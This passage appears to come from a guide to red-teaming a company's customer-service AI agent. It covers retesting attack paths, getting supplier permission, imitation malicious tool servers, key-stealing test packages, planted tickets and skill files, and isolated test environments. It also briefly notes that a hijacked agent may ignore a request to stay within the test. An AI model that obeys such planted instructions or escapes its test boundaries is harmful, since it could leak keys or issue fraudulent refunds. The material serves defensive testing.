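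A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't come back. The company can run the list automatically every night, and should add every attack its own testers discover. It should not report the result as a measure of how well the agent would resist a new attacker.

Skipping a retest after a change can leave several routes untested, because a new action may be reachable from every interface. An agent with four interfaces that outsiders can write to and three harmful actions has up to 12 combinations. Adding another action, such as sending vouchers, adds up to four more. The team only needs to test the paths that include the new action or a changed step. For example, after the company adds a confirmation step for refunds, the team should try to get past it and check whether the agent will send vouchers without asking anybody. A new version of the model needs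 a broader retest because it changes every path that relies on the model's judgement.

### Tests that involve suppliers

A company can authorise attacks on its own systems, but its permission does not make it legal to attack anyone else's. Testers need a supplier's written permission before they touch its live service. That permission should name the systems, the dates, the permitted methods and somebody who can stop the test. A supplier may reasonably refuse, since an attack on a shared tool server could affect its other customers.

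The team can do much of the testing without the supplier's systems. To test what a malicious tool server could do, it can build an imitation that returns false tracking information and connect a test copy of the agent to it. To test the gateway, it can put a harmless program in a private copy of the package, have the program try to read the provider key and contact a server the team controls, and see which attempts succeed. Nobody should upload such a package to a public registry, where strangers could install it.

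In these tests, the team can assume that an attacker has already taken over the supplier, because a customer has no good way to measure how likely that is. It can also assume that a staff password or vendor token has been stolen. A tester with the same permissions that customers gave Drift's chatbot could have counted the Salesforce records those permissions exposed, and searched those records for passwords, without attacking Salesloft.

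The test environment should be separate from the real one and contain invented customers, a refund tool that moves no money, and false credentials that raise an alarm if anyone tries to use them. Testers should block all network connections except those the test needs. They should enforce the block outside the agent, because an agent that follows a malicious instruction may also ignore a request to stay within the test. Afterwards, they should clear the agent's memory and delete the planted tickets, skill files and packages, because a fraudster could use a false refund approval left in a real customer's record.
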